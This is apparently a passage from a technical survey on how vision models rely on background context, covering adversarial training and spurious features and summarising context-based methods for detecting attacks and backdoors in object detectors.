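One way to measure the fit is normalised pointwise mutual information, which *ContextShift* (2026) uses to grade combinations of object and background when testing how much detectors depend on context:

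$$\text{NPMI}(o,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(o,b)}{P(o)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(o,b)}.$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information ranges from −1 to 1, and is 0 if object and background occur together as often as they would by chance. Suppose that in 1,000 photographs, 100 show a desk, 100 show a mouse, and 50 show both. The value for a mouse on a desk is 0.54. If 100 photographs show a boat and only one of them shows a desk, the value for a boat on a desk is −0.33.

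An alarm that flags rare combinations will sometimes go off when there is no attack. If 10 of 10,000 detected objects are under attack, an alarm that catches 9 of them but also goes off for 1% of the other objects will produce about 100 false alarms. An attacker can also avoid setting off the alarm by choosing a wrong label that fits the scene, or by making an object disappear where its absence would raise little suspicion, such as a mouse from a desk.

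*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes TRACE, a method that uses context less directly, to detect backdoors. These are rules that an attacker plants during training so that a visual trigger produces a chosen error. Detectors normally depend on the scene to recognise objects, but a trigger works largely regardless of its surroundings. A detection that depends unusually little on context can therefore reveal a trigger that creates false objects. For triggers that make objects vanish, TRACE checks for sharp local changes in which parts of the image influence the detector.

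The first of these signals would weaken if training made the detector ignore context altogether. The detector would then recognise ordinary objects, like the trigger, equally well in any surroundings, so the trigger would no longer stand out. Keeping a separate model of the scene could avoid this conflict, though an attacker could target that model too.

Other consistency checks don't need the scene to be typical. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the output of a model that draws boxes around objects with that of a model that outlines them, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack. Stronger attacks on one model caused more disagreement. The check worked well for pairs with similar architectures but was much less reliable for one pair with different architectures, particularly when the attack targeted the outlining model.

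## Does adversarial training reduce reliance on context?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against norm-bounded attacks. Experiments haven't confirmed that it also makes networks rely less on backgrounds, as it should if these attacks succeed because networks rely on spurious features. Some adversarially trained networks depend on backgrounds more than ordinary ones do, and the effect depends heavily on which norm limits the attack.

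### Spurious features and fragile features

A common argument traces adversarial vulnerability to a network's reliance on spurious correlations. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) sets it out in detail. It divides the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which doesn't. Style still helps to predict the label in the training images, so a network learns to use it, and an attacker can exploit that link. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) reaches the same diagnosis. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) applies it to context and names backgrounds and colours as possible causes.

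The method Zhang and colleagues derived from this argument improves accuracy under attack. But it trains on attacked images, and they note that it is similar to existing forms of adversarial training, so its success doesn't show that style caused the vulnerability.

The argument also merges two properties that can occur separately. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label $y$ (here −1 or 1), and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

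$$\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Neither condition requires the correlation to hold in a new setting. A lake behind a duck is a spurious feature, but changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 won't turn the lake into a forest. A faint texture in the duck's plumage is part of the duck but may be easy to alter. The survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) nevertheless treats "non-robust" and "spurious" as synonyms.

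Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features contain real information. They altered CIFAR-10 images slightly until an ordinary network gave a chosen wrong answer, labelled each image with that answer, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network did well on unmodified test images. Because the test images came from the same collection as the originals, the experiment doesn't show whether those features were core or spurious.

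*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a related test on Waterbirds that gives the common argument some support. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations relied heavily on the backgrounds, so an attack can exploit what a network has learned about backgrounds. When the training images contained realistic changes towards the other class, the networks relied on the birds, and worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than with ordinary training.

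Other attacks don't exploit any predictive feature. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one network, then tested the altered images on four copies trained from different random starting points. If the copies' answers barely changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of the original network rather than a pattern in the data. These "adversarial bugs" made up a sizable share of the successful weak attacks, while stronger attacks mostly manipulated predictive features. Editing the correlations in the training data would not obviously remove these quirks.

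Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who rebuilt CIFAR-10 to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images protected against attacks far less than adversarial training did, with 2.0% accuracy compared with 61.6% under attacks limited to 8/255.

### How an attack can make a shortcut worth using

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. They analyse a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from normally distributed features $X$. Apart from random noise, only the core features determine $Y$, but the spurious features correlate with them. If an attacker can add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, the expected squared error of a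 model with weights $\theta$ is

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} (Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle)^2\Big] = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the squared error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$. The attacker can always push the prediction $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ further from the correct answer, so training has to keep both the error without an attack and the weights small. The norm that limits the attack determines the norm that measures the weights, through $1/p + 1/q = 1$. $\|\theta\|_q$ is the Euclidean norm when the attack is limited in Euclidean norm ($p = 2$), and the sum of the absolute weights when it is limited in maximum norm ($p = \infty$).

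Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data, and $Y$ equals that value. A linear model predicts $Y$ perfectly with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one, or with a weight of 0.5 on each. The first pair of weights has a Euclidean norm of 1, and the second has a norm of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. An attack of the same Euclidean size therefore moves the second model's prediction 0.71 times as far, so adversarial training favours the equal split. If the spurious feature later has the same magnitude as the core feature but the opposite sign, the equal-split model predicts zero regardless of $Y$.

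Adversarial training can favour the shortcut even when using it makes ordinary predictions worse. For example, if the two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and the noise in $Y$ has standard deviation 0.1, then the squared error without an attack is 0.01 for the core feature alone and 0.06 for the equal split. When the attack's Euclidean size is limited to 0.1, the formula gives 0.036 for the core feature alone and 0.093 for the split, so the core feature alone is still better. When the limit is 1, the values are 1.17 and 0.84, so the split is better.

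Under a maximum-norm attack, sharing the weight brings no such benefit. The attacker can change both features by the full amount, so the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. But maximum-norm training also favours the spurious feature when that feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of one third on it gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the attacker can do only a third of the damage.

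A calculation suggests why Euclidean attacks might affect backgrounds in particular. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Suppose a bird covers 10,000 of them, and an attacker can disguise either the bird or the background by changing each of its values by 0.02. The Euclidean norm of the change is 2.0 for the bird and 7.5 for the background, so an attacker with a limit of 5 could disguise the bird but not the background. The maximum norm of the change is 0.02 in both cases.

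### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Ten had trained against Euclidean attacks, with limits from 0.25 to 5, and ten against maximum-norm attacks, with limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The table shows how many had a larger gap than ordinary networks did:

| | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|
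| Background gap on ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gap between usual and unusual backgrounds on Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Euclidean training increased reliance on backgrounds fairly consistently. The five or six out of ten for maximum-norm training is close to what chance would produce if that training had no effect. The gaps mostly grew as the training attacks got stronger. Replacing own-class backgrounds with random ones removed 18.9% of the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained with a Euclidean limit of 5, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

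For Waterbirds, they trained only a new last layer, to keep the rest of each network adversarially trained. The gaps therefore measure how easily a classifier can pick up the background from existing features, not what full adversarial training on Waterbirds would produce.

Moayeri and colleagues also used the noise test from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. Models became less sensitive to the foreground relative to the background after adversarial training under either norm. In a similar test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this relative sensitivity fell only after training under the Euclidean norm. They suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale in the 1,000-class data because the classes are finer and the pictures more varied.

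Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. The ResNet-50 scored 75.8% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 56.1% after training with a Euclidean limit of 5. This complicates the comparison because weaker networks may rely more on backgrounds for reasons unrelated to attacks. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the ResNet-50 with less training data had the larger background gap. But accuracy can't easily explain the difference between the norms. Maximum-norm training with a limit of 8/255 lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 54.5%, and the two kinds of training lowered accuracy by similar amounts across the range of limits.

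Differences in accuracy are a more serious problem for interpreting results on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and rooms. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy and found that this ratio was lower after adversarial training. The corresponding ratio hardly changed for ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect the whole picture but leave objects in their usual settings. They conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to distribution shift only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

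However, the ObjectNet ratio would probably fall for any weaker network. A drop of 43 points was typical of the networks that Barbu and colleagues tested. After a drop of that size, a network that starts at 80% keeps 46% of its accuracy, but one that starts at 60% keeps only 28%. The ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds results are better evidence because those tests vary only the background.

Moayeri and colleagues got broadly similar results from 21 further models, including wide ResNets and five other architectures. The background gap of a wide ResNet-50 was 50% larger after adversarial training with a Euclidean limit of 5 than after ordinary training. But some maximum-norm models had smaller gaps than the ordinary network. The theory explains why maximum-norm training might leave reliance on spurious features unchanged, but not why it would reduce that reliance.

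### A shortcut that resisted attack

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a colour shortcut to CIFAR-10 and measured how it affected vulnerability to adversarial attacks. They raised the red channel by 0.25 in most images from five classes, and did the same to the green channel in most images from the other five. In the strongest version, 95% of the images followed this pattern. They trained ResNet-18 networks on unattacked images, then attacked test images that had the same colour pattern.

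Accuracy under attack rose as the link between colour and class grew stronger, and the gain was up to four times as large as on clean images. A likely reason is that the tint of 0.25, about 64/255, is eight times the common attack limit of 8/255. An attacker with that limit can't erase the tint, so the network can still use it to rule out half the classes. A version with brighter and darker images gave a similar result.

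In Moayeri and colleagues' experiment, colour still predicted the label at test time. If they had swapped the colours, a network that relied on them would have made mistakes without any attack, and an attacker who could recolour the images could have caused the same mistakes. The experiment disproves the claim that every spurious feature makes a network easier to attack, but it doesn't show that shortcuts are a dependable defence.

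They found the same pattern with backgrounds. They fine-tuned adversarially trained networks on objects with either own-class or random backgrounds, then attacked each network on new images of the kind it had trained on. The networks fine-tuned with own-class backgrounds did better, and in nearly all cases their advantage was larger under attack than on clean images.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features they studied may differ from those in the earlier arguments, so both accounts can be partly right. Adversarial training may remove fragile spurious features while increasing reliance on ones that are hard to alter, such as a lake in the background. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which adversarial training discarded exactly 70 features at every setting, the same number as had been built to be fragile. Removing features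 because they are fragile does not protect against reliance on a background that is hard to alter.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses sensitivity to perturbation to find minority examples, the images that break the spurious correlation. After ordinary training, a fixed perturbation changes the network's answer far more often on these images than on images that follow the correlation. Kumar attributes this to the network using one shared rule for the usual images and fitting the exceptions individually. Rebalancing the training data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

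### Newer networks and a narrower theory

The networks in the 2022 tests were mostly ResNets, and later results suggest that the effect is not universal. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured "object focus", defined as 1 minus the background gap, for 326 ImageNet models. These are the averages for 11 adversarially trained models and their ordinary counterparts:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
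|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Share of accuracy kept under attack | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Decisions based on shape rather than texture | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The difference in object focus corresponds to a background gap of about 7 points instead of 6 and was not statistically significant. Several newer adversarially trained transformers and ConvNeXt networks scored 0.94 or 0.95. Adversarially trained models are less accurate to begin with, so an equal gap in points can be a larger relative loss. But these figures don't show the large increase that Moayeri and colleagues found with strong Euclidean training.

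The choice of norm may explain part of the difference. Recent robust ImageNet models are often trained against maximum-norm attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generated its test images with four models, all trained this way with a limit of 4/255. The 2022 results for the maximum norm were already mixed.

Adversarial training more than doubled the share of decisions based on shape, yet object focus stayed almost the same, which suggests that a network can rely on shape without ignoring context. Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found that object focus and resistance to attack tend to rise together. But both also tend to rise with accuracy, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

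Results can also differ between backgrounds that an attacker optimises and backgrounds that are merely different. *ObjectCompose* (2024) reports that adversarially trained ResNets lost considerable accuracy when objects appeared on ordinary new backgrounds. On backgrounds altered to cause errors, networks trained with a higher attack limit were more accurate. Adversarial training seems to have helped against background attacks without removing the networks' dependence on natural scenery.

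Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examine when the trade-off occurs. They study a linear classifier on data with one core and one spurious attribute, varying how easily each attribute separates the classes and how often the spurious attribute matches the label. To keep the mathematics tractable, they attack a classifier trained on clean data, then train a second classifier on the attacked data.

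Training with maximum-norm attacks improved accuracy on balanced test data when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, it helped only if the core attribute was easier to separate than the spurious one. Training with Euclidean attacks did not consistently improve accuracy.

A small example suggests why a moderate correlation matters. Suppose each attribute has an average size of 1 and the spurious attribute matches the label 70% of the time. Its average agreement with the label is then $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, compared with 1 for the core attribute. A maximum-norm attack of 0.1 lowers these values to 0.3 and 0.9, a loss of 25% for the spurious attribute but only 10% for the core attribute. If the spurious attribute matches the label 95% of the time, its value falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a loss of 11%, which is almost the same as the core attribute's 10%.

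Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions with standard adversarial training, but only on synthetic data. Both their theory and that of Moayeri and colleagues assume a linear model with separate core and spurious features. That assumption suits a bird in front of a lake better than a colour that covers the whole image. The theory of Moayeri and colleagues also describes the expected loss and leaves out errors from having too few training examples.

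### Training for both kinds of robustness

Making a network focus on the object can make it somewhat more resistant to attack. *Top-GAP* (2024) describes a method that does this without adversarial training, and reports that the resulting networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones. Attacks that changed only background pixels became less effective than attacks on the object. The linear analysis of contextual attacks predicts this partial protection.

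Other methods build both aims into the loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) extends Group DRO by also considering the worst nearby version of each group's data:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \sup_{Q:\, d(Q, \hat P_g) \le \epsilon_g} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the training data of group $g$ and $Q$ is any distribution within distance $\epsilon_g$ of it. On Waterbirds, this would mean minimising the loss on perturbed versions of whichever group the network handles worst. The main aim is to allow for shifts within groups and for errors from small samples, not to resist a determined attacker. Like Group DRO, the method still needs examples that break the correlation.

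The choice of groups determines whether such a method addresses context. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) combines adversarial training with a worst-group objective, but uses the classes as its groups. On Waterbirds, the few waterbirds on land would then share a group with the many on water, and a network could still do well on that group by recognising water. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) instead proposes adversarial training domain by domain, aiming to improve accuracy in new domains.

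The formula of Moayeri and colleagues suggests a more direct combination, replacing the backgrounds first and then training adversarially on the resulting images. If the spurious feature is independent of the core feature, giving it any weight increases both the ordinary error and the size of the weights, so using it cannot lower the adversarial loss under either norm.

Moayeri and colleagues came close to testing this when they fine-tuned adversarially trained networks on random backgrounds. But they fine-tuned on clean images and tested each network under attack only on the kind of background it had trained on. A full test would train networks with and without random backgrounds, then attack them on the same misleading scenes.
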